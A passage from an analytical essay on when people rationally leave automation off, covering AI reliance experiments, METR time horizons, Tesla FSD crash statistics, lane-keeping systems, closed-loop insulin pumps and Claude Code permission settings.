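In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, an AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that participants would have done better by following it every time. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

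The method requires the correct answer to every case and the answer the person would have given alone. Experimenters can collect both, but a car's records don't show how the same trip would have gone in the other mode. The main analysis also scores the ideal decision-maker as if it knew how each case would turn out, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done. To reduce this problem, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and reached the same conclusions.

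### Do AI models have autonomy to spare?

Anthropic claims that AI models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang." Under the engagement rule, this would mean that people are withholding many tasks that would score above zero. To support the claim, the company compares its records of how long Claude Code runs with test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

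METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

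In February 2026, Anthropic cited METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The difference may look like unused capability, and METR's newer figure makes it look even larger.

But the five-hour horizon is how long the work would take a person, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent can do five hours of human work in half an hour, a 42-minute turn may already exceed that horizon. A short turn also doesn't usually mean that the user withheld autonomy, since the agent ends most turns itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion in the main text that the two measures together suggest people give models less latitude than the models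 can handle.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most people would want from an agent they had left alone. In METR's 2025 results, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio and the shape of the curve still held, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would be about five hours at 80% and about eight minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is only a rough illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI.

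The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Even a precise horizon gives only one term in the engagement rule, the failure rate *a*, and METR measures that rate without real consequences or a person to help. Suppose someone gives an agent a task at which it fails half the time. If automatic tests catch 95% of its failures, the chance of an uncaught failure is 2.5%. If the only check is a hurried read that catches half of them, the chance is 25%. It could be reasonable to give the same agent little supervision in the first case but supervise it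 closely in the second.

Agents also seem to do worse in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how its own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

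Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such in-house figures with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the implied horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If that is right, much of the apparent overhang exists because benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work.

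Judgement is another weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who lets an agent write code but not decide what to build may be right to limit it that way.

### Why there may still be a gap

Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI supports the case for an overhang even without METR's figures. Anthropic's staff stepped in less often as their success rate on the hardest tasks rose. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks while the agents succeeded more often. If people had already been handing over everything the agents could manage, harder tasks should have led to more failures. But the models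 were improving over the same period, so people may just have been keeping pace with them. Both companies also sell agents and benefit if customers give those agents more to do.

Experimental evidence suggests that people are slow to notice how good an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and in each trial could accept the AI's answer or act on their own. As they saw how it performed, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would raise it to about 70%. Participants relied mainly on these estimates when deciding whether to delegate.

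Participants also carried their beliefs from one kind of task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. If people respond to new models in the same way, their use will lag behind capability whenever it rises quickly. Slow learning would also keep people relying on a system that had got worse. The experiment doesn't show how long such a lag would last, because it took place in a single session and the AI's accuracy on each task was fixed.

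The engagement rule provides a more direct argument that many users are probably checking more actions than is worthwhile. Many of the actions that Claude Code users approve by hand can do little harm. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. When a mistake is easy to undo, *L* is small, so even a fairly high failure rate adds little to the expected loss. But each approval still takes just as much of the user's time and attention.

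That doesn't justify approving everything automatically. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8% is about 8,000, and one deleted database could outweigh the time saved on thousands of harmless edits. The estimates also describe API traffic, which may differ from Claude Code use. The largest gains would come from requiring approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage, which would reduce both supervision and discrimination loss.

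The argument is strongest for software, where a user can run the code and see whether it works, so *q* can be high while *S* stays low. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort. If a lawyer has to reread every case an agent cites, supervision can take nearly as much effort as doing the research, and leaving the agent off may be the right choice even when it rarely makes a mistake.

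## When is leaving the automation off a sound judgement?

Leaving automation off can be a sound judgement even when the automation works well. A driver who keeps a partial driving system off still has automatic emergency braking, avoids the work of supervising the system, and would have been responsible for a crash either way. If the system doesn't make driving safer, its only benefit is convenience, which drivers can judge for themselves.

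### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The best independent test is *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. It used police reports from 17 states to compare the crash rates of Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment. Some of the cars had only safety systems that step in when a crash threatens, such as emergency braking and lane-departure prevention. Others also had partial automation, which continuously steers and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The analysis adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

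The table shows how much lower the crash rate was in cars with partial automation than in cars with only the relevant safety system.

| | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Rogue, lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, lane departures | 11% lower (not significant) | No significant difference |

Some other difference in the cars or their owners probably explains much of the gap that seems to favour partial automation in the Rogue's motorway results. The gap was at least as large on slow roads (right-hand column), where drivers rarely use these systems. Below 37 mph, the Rogue's system could centre the car in its lane only when following another vehicle. Cicchino suggests better headlights, since the gap in lane departures was wider in the dark, or different driving habits among people who chose the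 optional system. The study found no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

Emergency braking did much better. Rogues that had it but no partial automation had about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways as those without emergency braking, and earlier studies of several makes also found reductions of up to 50%. Drivers don't need to supervise it, so under the engagement rule it offers a large safety benefit and requires almost no attention.

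Partial automation may still affect crash rates, even though there is no clear evidence that it does. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when it was on. In a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that Cicchino cites, drivers never used the system in 28% of equipped cars, and in nearly half of the rest they used it for less than 10% of the distance they drove on eligible roads. If a system prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, and drivers had it on for 20% of their miles, crashes would fall by only 6% overall. The BMW result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

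The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, so they are a poor guide to what Tesla sells now. But some reasons for caution still apply to any system that a driver has to supervise. Cicchino cites research in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer, and did more things unrelated to driving.

### Tesla's comparison and what it leaves out

Tesla reports much larger benefits for FSD. Its European safety dossier compares major collisions with FSD to those during manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, such as emergency braking. The data cover North America from January to October 2025, and a major collision is one that set off an airbag or a similar restraint.

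| Road type | Manual, per million miles | FSD, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access roads | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |

These rates are for FSD with a human supervisor, which is the right thing to measure for someone deciding whether to switch it on. Tesla also counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel just before impact.

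Tesla also publishes a comparison with the US average, but that is less useful to an owner, whose alternative to FSD is driving the same Tesla by hand. The average vehicle on North American roads is more than 12 years old. The national data also had no highway breakdown that matched Tesla's, so the company estimated one from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars.

The main objection to the comparison within Tesla's fleet is that drivers choose where to use FSD. Adjusting for road type corrects part of this bias. Across all roads, FSD's crash rate was 61% below the manual rate, but FSD did a far larger share of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as people did, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged, its overall rate would have been 48% below the manual rate.

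Selection within each type of road could still affect the comparison. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that FSD and human drivers are equally safe on highways, with 0.1 major collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 0.6 in hard ones. If 23% of manual miles but only 3% of FSD miles are in hard conditions, the rates would be 0.215 for manual driving and 0.115 for FSD, almost exactly what Tesla reports.

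That example assumes very strong selection, and explaining the 69% gap on arterial roads would require even stronger selection. The cars may differ too, because all the FSD miles come from Teslas with newer hardware. FSD with an attentive driver is probably somewhat safer than manual driving on at least some roads, and Tesla's percentages probably overstate the difference. A fairer test would give free FSD to a random half of a group of owners and compare all crashes in both halves, whether or not FSD was on.

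### Crash counts in 2026

Federal reports from 2026 look worse for Tesla. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla reported 135 such crashes for March, 209 for June and 236 for July, its highest monthly total, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths.

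Comma.ai, a Tesla rival, is also under scrutiny. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the regulator is examining the company's driver-assistance system after crashes into stopped vehicles.

These figures are crash counts, not rates. If Tesla's systems drove 600 million miles in March and 1.2 billion in July, crashes per million miles fell from 0.23 to 0.20. If they drove only 900 million miles in July, the rate rose to 0.26. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted the counts for distance, and that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. Under the 30-second rule, the counts also include crashes where the driver had already taken over.

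Federal crash counts rose 75% from March to July, while FSD subscriptions grew by only 36% in the six months from the end of March. New customers alone don't account for the rise. But existing customers may have used FSD more, and the counts also include crashes with the simpler Autopilot.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that safety really has got worse. It counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla driver assistance from January to September 2026, 171% more than a year earlier, and says that crashes grew faster than miles. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. At the crash rates in Tesla's dossier, that shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7%, so harder roads would explain little of a large deterioration. However, NHTSA changed its reporting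 rules in June 2025, in the middle of the earlier period, which weakens the year-on-year comparison.

Better reporting could settle much of this. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require standardised monthly figures for miles driven and to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. For now, a driver who keeps FSD off for safety reasons disagrees with Tesla's evidence, but that evidence isn't strong enough to show the driver is wrong.

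### When the user answers for the system's mistakes

A user who has to answer for every mistake a system makes might reasonably decline to use it, even if the evidence showed that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. FSD's drivers are in this position, since Tesla's dossier gives them "full responsibility" for watching the road and intervening.

Drivers are also responsible for crashes in manual driving, so responsibility alone doesn't show that leaving the automation off is sound. If the penalty for a crash were the same either way and supervising the automation took no effort, the safer option would also carry less liability.

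But supervision takes effort, and a driver who is liable can't cut back on it. In the highway trip from the engagement rule, automation saves 10 units of effort and takes 2 to set up. If it also reduces expected losses by 1, but the driver has to watch so closely that supervision takes 10, the score is 10 − 10 − 2 + 1 = −1, and the driver should leave the system off even though using it is safer. If the maker took responsibility and the driver could read a book instead, the score would be 10 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 9.

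The penalties for errors may also be unequal. Suppose serious errors occur in 2% of filings when a lawyer does the research and in 1% when an AI agent does it. The lawyer's penalty, in corrections and embarrassment, is 10 units for their own error but 50 for the agent's, because the court sees the agent's error as a failure to check. The expected penalty per filing is 0.2 units without the agent and 0.5 with it. Refusing the agent is reasonable for the lawyer, although the clients would get fewer errors if the lawyer used it.

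The lawyer in this example may have an accurate view of the agent's ability. Reducing the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5% would leave an expected cost of 0.25, so the lawyer would still refuse. Sharing the liability would change the decision much sooner, by reducing the lawyer's cost for each agent error to below 20.

### Why ignoring an alarm can be sensible

Some automation alerts people instead of acting. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and such alarms can make it sensible to ignore even a detector that seems excellent.

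Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The detector catches 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. An operator who responds to all of them will respond to about 50 false alarms for each hazard found. If missing a hazard is less than about 51 times as bad as checking an alarm, the operator does better to ignore the alarms altogether. Checking is obviously worthwhile for a smoke alarm in a hotel, but it may not be for a warning that a car has drifted slightly towards a lane marking on an empty road.

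Operators can often do better than either extreme by using other information. Suppose a second cue, such as an unusual noise, accompanies 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. An operator who checks only the alarms with the noise will investigate about 590 and find 89 of the 99 hazards. That operator ignores 88% of alarms, which would look like serious neglect in a record of alarms and responses.

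Detecting every hazard would still leave only 2% of alarms real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. When the detector gives no alarm, a hazard is present in only about one case in 95,000. An operator can therefore reasonably doubt its alarms and still rely on it when it is silent.

A coding agent's permission requests create a similar problem, since only about one action in 125 in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible. A user who stops reading the requests closely is responding to how rare irreversible actions are.

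### Were programmers better off without AI?

A randomised trial supports the decision of experienced programmers who avoided AI in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had known for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks. With AI allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

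The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR (2025), which ran the trial, thought the misjudgement was a more robust finding than the slowdown. The misjudgement also matters more for interpreting usage records, because it means people can keep choosing a tool that slows them down. The trial tested AI assistance in general, not the decision to let an agent act without approval, so it applies only indirectly to autonomy features.

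The slowdown is now in the past. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. The people who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay away.

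The results moved in AI's favour. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR (2026) believes the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers more selective.

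Part of the change came from the tools. During 2025, more developers started using agents such as Claude Code, and some did other work while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to measure. Models have improved further since. In METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That 1.8-times speed-up is over an earlier AI model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

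METR (2026) expects gains in speed to exceed gains in value, because people use AI to build things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't really need. In its survey published in May, participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to treat any self-reported gain with caution.

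Someone also has to check the extra code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. Programmers can therefore no longer cite the 2025 slowdown as a reason to avoid AI. A team whose reviewers can't keep up has a better reason to limit how much code its agents produce.

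### Do people leave it off where it is weak?

If non-users are exercising sound judgement, they should leave the system off mainly where it does worse than they would, and less often as it improves. The North American figures in Tesla's dossier allow a rough check of both predictions.

| Road type | FSD's share of miles, 2025 | Major collisions avoided per million FSD miles, 2025 | Growth in FSD miles, 2024 to 2025 | Change in FSD's major collision rate |
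|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 9.5% | 0.10 | 4.2 times | +17% (not significant) |
| Arterial roads | 7.4% | 0.32 | 4.9 times | −40% (not significant) |
| Urban collectors | 4.8% | 0.38 | 5.4 times | −43% |
| Local access roads | 2.8% | 0.40 | 6.1 times | −43% (not significant) |

The data fit the second expectation fairly well. FSD miles grew fastest on the smaller roads, where its collision rate seems to have fallen, and slowest on highways, where it did not. Growth in the number of cars with FSD can't easily explain that difference, because it would have added miles on every type of road. But the same update may have made FSD more pleasant to use in towns as well as safer, and the fall in the collision rate is statistically significant only on urban collectors.

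The first expectation is harder to confirm. Drivers use FSD least on local roads, where it has about five times as many major collisions per mile as on highways. But people driving themselves also crash nearly five times as often there. Taken at face value, Tesla's figures suggest that drivers use FSD least where it would prevent the most crashes per mile. That would be poor judgement about safety, unless drivers use FSD only on the easiest local streets, which would make it look safer there than it is. Many local trips may also be too short to bother turning it on. Cicchino cites studies showing that drivers use partial automation less on curves. That is a clearer sign of caution, since curves can raise the risk of running off the road.

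The trend in 2026 could also be evidence against sound judgement. If Motorhead is right that crashes have grown faster than miles, well-informed owners should have become more cautious, yet subscriptions rose and more of the driving moved to city streets. Programmers have rightly become less reluctant to use AI as the tools have improved, but the developers in the 2025 trial were already enthusiastic about tools that slowed them down.

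## How much non-use comes from design?

If people leave a feature off because it is poorly designed, a better design should increase use even if their opinion of the system's ability stays the same. Several makers have redesigned features that people were leaving off, and there are usage figures from before and after. But makers seldom change one thing at a time. A version that interrupts less often usually works better too, so use can rise because people have good reason to trust it more, as well as because it annoys them less.

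### Lane systems

A lane departure warning beeps, flashes or vibrates when a car drifts over a lane marking without its indicator on. Lane departure prevention also steers or brakes slightly to bring the car back. Many cars include these systems as standard, so having one doesn't mean the buyer wanted it. The systems are useful evidence because IIHS counted how many drivers left them on in 2016 and again in 2023.

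The researchers visited dealerships around Washington, DC, and checked the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service. They counted only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so they saw whatever the owner had left. Checking the cars directly avoids the poor memories and flattering answers that can distort drivers' own accounts. But the researchers checked each car only once, and they couldn't tell an owner who had never opened the settings menu from one who had decided to keep the system on.

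In 2016, 51% of 983 cars had their lane system on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). Drivers left warnings on more often when the warnings vibrated the seat or steering wheel (54%) than when they beeped (46%). Both kinds can go off fairly often in normal driving, when there is no danger. The lane system was on in 86% of Volvo XC90s. XC90 drivers had to go through several steps in a menu to turn it off, while most other cars had a button that did so with one press.

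In the later count, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) found lane systems switched on in 87% of 2,384 cars, a figure that includes cars with only the warnings on. Among cars with lane departure prevention, 76% had the steering on and 11% had only the warnings on. On Fords, warnings alone (42%) were more common than steering (35%).

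Aimee Cox, who led the study, says in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) that newer designs make lane systems "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Only the reduced annoyance makes the system better for the driver. Suppose a driver expects 5 units of annoyance from a lane system and no benefit. The driver will turn it off if that takes 1 unit of effort, but will leave it on if finding the right menu takes 10. A researcher at the dealership will then count the driver as a user.

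It is possible to estimate roughly how much two of the design changes contributed. Cars with lane departure prevention made up 44% of the 2016 sample and 99% of the later one, and in 2016 they were 35% more likely than warning-only cars to have their system on. Just over half of the cars in 2023 had the off switch in a menu, and those were 15% more likely to have the system on than cars with a button. Applying these ratios to the 2016 figure gives the following:

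| | Lane system on |
|---|---|
| 2016 sample | 51% |
| With steering on 99% of cars instead of 44% | about 60% |
| With menus on half of the cars as well | about 64% |
| 2023 sample | 87% |

On this estimate, steering and menus account for about 13 of the 36 percentage points. The effect of steering appears larger in the 2023 data, which would bring the third row to about 68%, but that sample had only 22 warning-only cars. Both ratios also come from comparing different cars, and a maker that moved the switch into a menu may have improved the system in other ways.

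The change from beeping to vibrating probably explains some of the rest. Hyundai and Kia, the two makes that still relied mainly on audible warnings, had the lowest rates of use. Part of the rise also comes from which cars were sampled. The researchers spent longer at Mazda and Volvo dealerships, so those two makes each supplied about a third of the sample, and nearly every Mazda had its system on. Leaving out the Mazdas lowers the overall figure to about 82%. But the mix of makes can't explain the whole rise, because use of lane departure prevention also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo.

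Some of the increase may reflect sound judgement by drivers. Cox and colleagues cite work by Reagan and others showing that the prevention systems drivers used most also stepped in earlier and prevented more drifts, so people who switched off the weaker systems were at least partly right about them. Drivers also lost little by switching off systems that only gave warnings, which reduced lane-departure crashes by just 3% to 11%.

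Among cars of the same age, the lane system was 2% less likely to be on for each extra 10,000 miles driven. This could be because some drivers tolerate the system for a while and then turn it off, though people who drive a lot may also differ in other ways.

### Insulin pumps

The first closed-loop insulin pump on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, took a lot of work to keep in closed-loop mode. Users had to calibrate its glucose sensor two to four times a day by pricking a finger and entering the result, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. The pump also left closed-loop mode by itself in some conditions, such as a long spell of high glucose, and returned to its preset doses. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, children aged 7 to 13 had an average of 5.8 exits from closed-loop mode a week.

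Alarms accompanied much of this, often at night. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review, describes a survey in which about a quarter of parents admitted not responding when their child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly.

At Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, 71 children started using the 670G's closed-loop mode. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) followed the 52 with enough data. On average, they spent 78% of their time in closed-loop mode at four weeks, 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Sensor wear fell less, from 85% of the time at four weeks to 79% at six months, so most of the decline came from leaving the mode off rather than taking the equipment off.

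The average doesn't show the growing split between the children. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 21 to 34 points, and six children had stopped using the mode by six months. If all six were among the 45 children with data at that point and were counted as zero, the other 39 still averaged about 73%.

Many families apparently believed that the system worked but found it hard to live with, so distrust doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Of the 38 families who answered a questionnaire, 32 said that closed-loop mode had improved glucose control. The share of time that the children's sensor readings were in the target range also rose, from 60% before they started to 66% at six months. The most common complaints were the frequent exits and parents' loss of the ability to follow their child's glucose remotely (12 families each), followed by alarms that disturbed sleep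 (10). Only five complained that glucose control hadn't improved as much as they had been led to expect.

Medtronic's next system, the MiniMed 780G, was easier to keep in closed-loop mode. The company changed the conditions that caused exits, let users choose a lower glucose target and had the pump give small correction doses automatically. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) found that 4,120 users spent 94% of their time in closed-loop mode and had only 0.9 exits a week each, more than half of which they started themselves.

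Comparing 63% with 94% exaggerates the effect of the redesign. Da Silva's team, which included Medtronic staff, followed users for an average of only 54 days and could not count the people who had given up. *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents* is closer to the Australian study in participants' age and length of follow-up. Its 83 young people were still using the 780G's closed-loop mode 93% of the time at six months, but they attended a different clinic and may have differed from the Perth children in other ways.

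The fairest comparison comes from a randomised trial described in *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021). In the trial, 113 people aged 14 to 29 used each of the two algorithms for three months. The new algorithm produced fewer alerts and exits, and people kept it on for more of the time.

| Comparison | 670G | 780G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth children at four weeks; Da Silva's users over 54 days on average | 78% | 94% | 16 points |
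| Perth children and 83 other young people, both at six months | 63% | 93% | 30 points |
| The same people in a randomised trial | 75% | 86% | 11 points |

Even the 11 points in the trial may not all be due to fewer interruptions. The new algorithm also kept people's glucose in the target range 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the old one, so they had more reason to use it. Fewer calibrations can't explain much of the high use among Da Silva's users, who still pricked their fingers 3.4 times a day. A sensor that needs no fingerstick calibration came later, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*.

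*Adolescents' Experiences of Using a Smartphone Application Hosting a Closed-loop Algorithm* comes closer to testing the interface alone. It is an interview study of teenagers who had moved from an earlier closed-loop set-up to a phone app. All of them welcomed the end of calibration alerts, which had disturbed their nights, and some liked being able to silence alarms easily at school. Interviews can't show how much more the teenagers used the system as a result.

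The same design can also burden some people more than others. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that everyday use of the 670G ranged from 63% to 90%, compared with 90% to 99% for later systems. In trials with specialist staff on hand, preschool children and adults over 60 both used the 670G's closed-loop mode 93% of the time, though parents presumably did most of the work for the preschoolers.

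### Could training make up for a difficult design?

A clinic in Qatar had much better results with the 670G than the Perth hospital. Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020), in *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, followed 30 children who started on the pump after 10 days of structured training. Families first attended two one-hour sessions on how the system worked and what it would require of them. They then had two hours of training a day for five days, while the children wore the sensor but still injected their insulin. After three days with the pump in manual mode, the children switched to closed-loop mode.

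All 30 were still using it a year later, and they used it 85% to 90% of the time throughout. Exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 by three months. The clinic's staff also helped by adjusting the pumps' settings, including raising mealtime doses.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this came from the training. The Perth children also had training and regular reviews of their pump data in the first month. A more important difference may be how much each group stood to gain. The Perth children had used insulin pumps for an average of 3.3 years, and their glucose was already in the target range 60% of the time. The children in Qatar had been injecting insulin and were in range only 47% of the time. That rose to 72% within a month of starting closed-loop mode, so they got a large benefit in return for putting up with the alarms and finger pricks.

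Training can't help people who never start closed-loop mode. Nefs describes a study of 32 adults in which 31% never started it, which would be 10 people. With so few patients, the true rate at a similar clinic could be anywhere from about 18% to 49%. These 10 never experienced forced exits, though they may have heard about them or found the set-up daunting. Nefs also discusses research in which health professionals recommended pumps to patients they considered suitable, and were often wrong about who was. If staff expect a patient to struggle, they may put less effort into getting that patient started. Usage records would show no closed-loop time whether the patient was put off or the staff made less effort.

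### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Careful users might approve as many commands as careless ones, since most commands are routine and harmless, so the high approval rate is not conclusive evidence for Anthropic's view that many users click without reading. The comparison with plans isn't decisive either, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach but have little to disagree with in a command to list the files in a folder. An experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command is better evidence of careless approval.

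The settings data are more useful here, because they show what people did to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's figures include the following, some of them as of June 2026:

| Setting | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Users with a standing rule allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python | 43% |
| Users with a standing rule allowing every shell command | 5% |
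| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

A rule that allows any Python command is almost as permissive as one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with standing rules for shell commands was growing by about 1 percentage point a week.

These users wanted more autonomy from the agent, or at least fewer questions, and many got it by removing the checks. Auto mode offered a middle way by using a classifier to block risky actions, but Anthropic, which first tested it in March 2026, didn't extend it to the Pro plan until May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Users had to turn it on themselves, and until August they paid for the extra tokens (units of text) that the classifier used. So low use of auto mode in the spring would have been poor evidence that programmers distrusted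 it.

On 7 August, Anthropic dropped the charge and announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. People who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had set one might be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers to give administrators time to review it.

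Anthropic has not published how many people stayed in auto mode after the switch. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, again without giving a figure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) comes closest to one, quoting Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" there uses it. But auto mode is also the default inside Anthropic, and the staff work for the company that built it. At Garner Health, which also uses Claude Code, management made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

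The most revealing number would be how many people accepted the one-time offer to switch, because they had already chosen something else and had to decide again. Customers who stayed on the old default for longer could also serve as a comparison group, though programmers at a large company may behave differently from people paying for a Pro plan.

### Defaults and options people don't notice

A default can change how many people use a feature without changing what anybody thinks of it. Suppose 30 out of 100 drivers want a feature enough to switch it on, 20 dislike it enough to switch it off, and 50 never change the settings. Then 30 drivers will use the feature if it is off by default, and 80 will if it is on.

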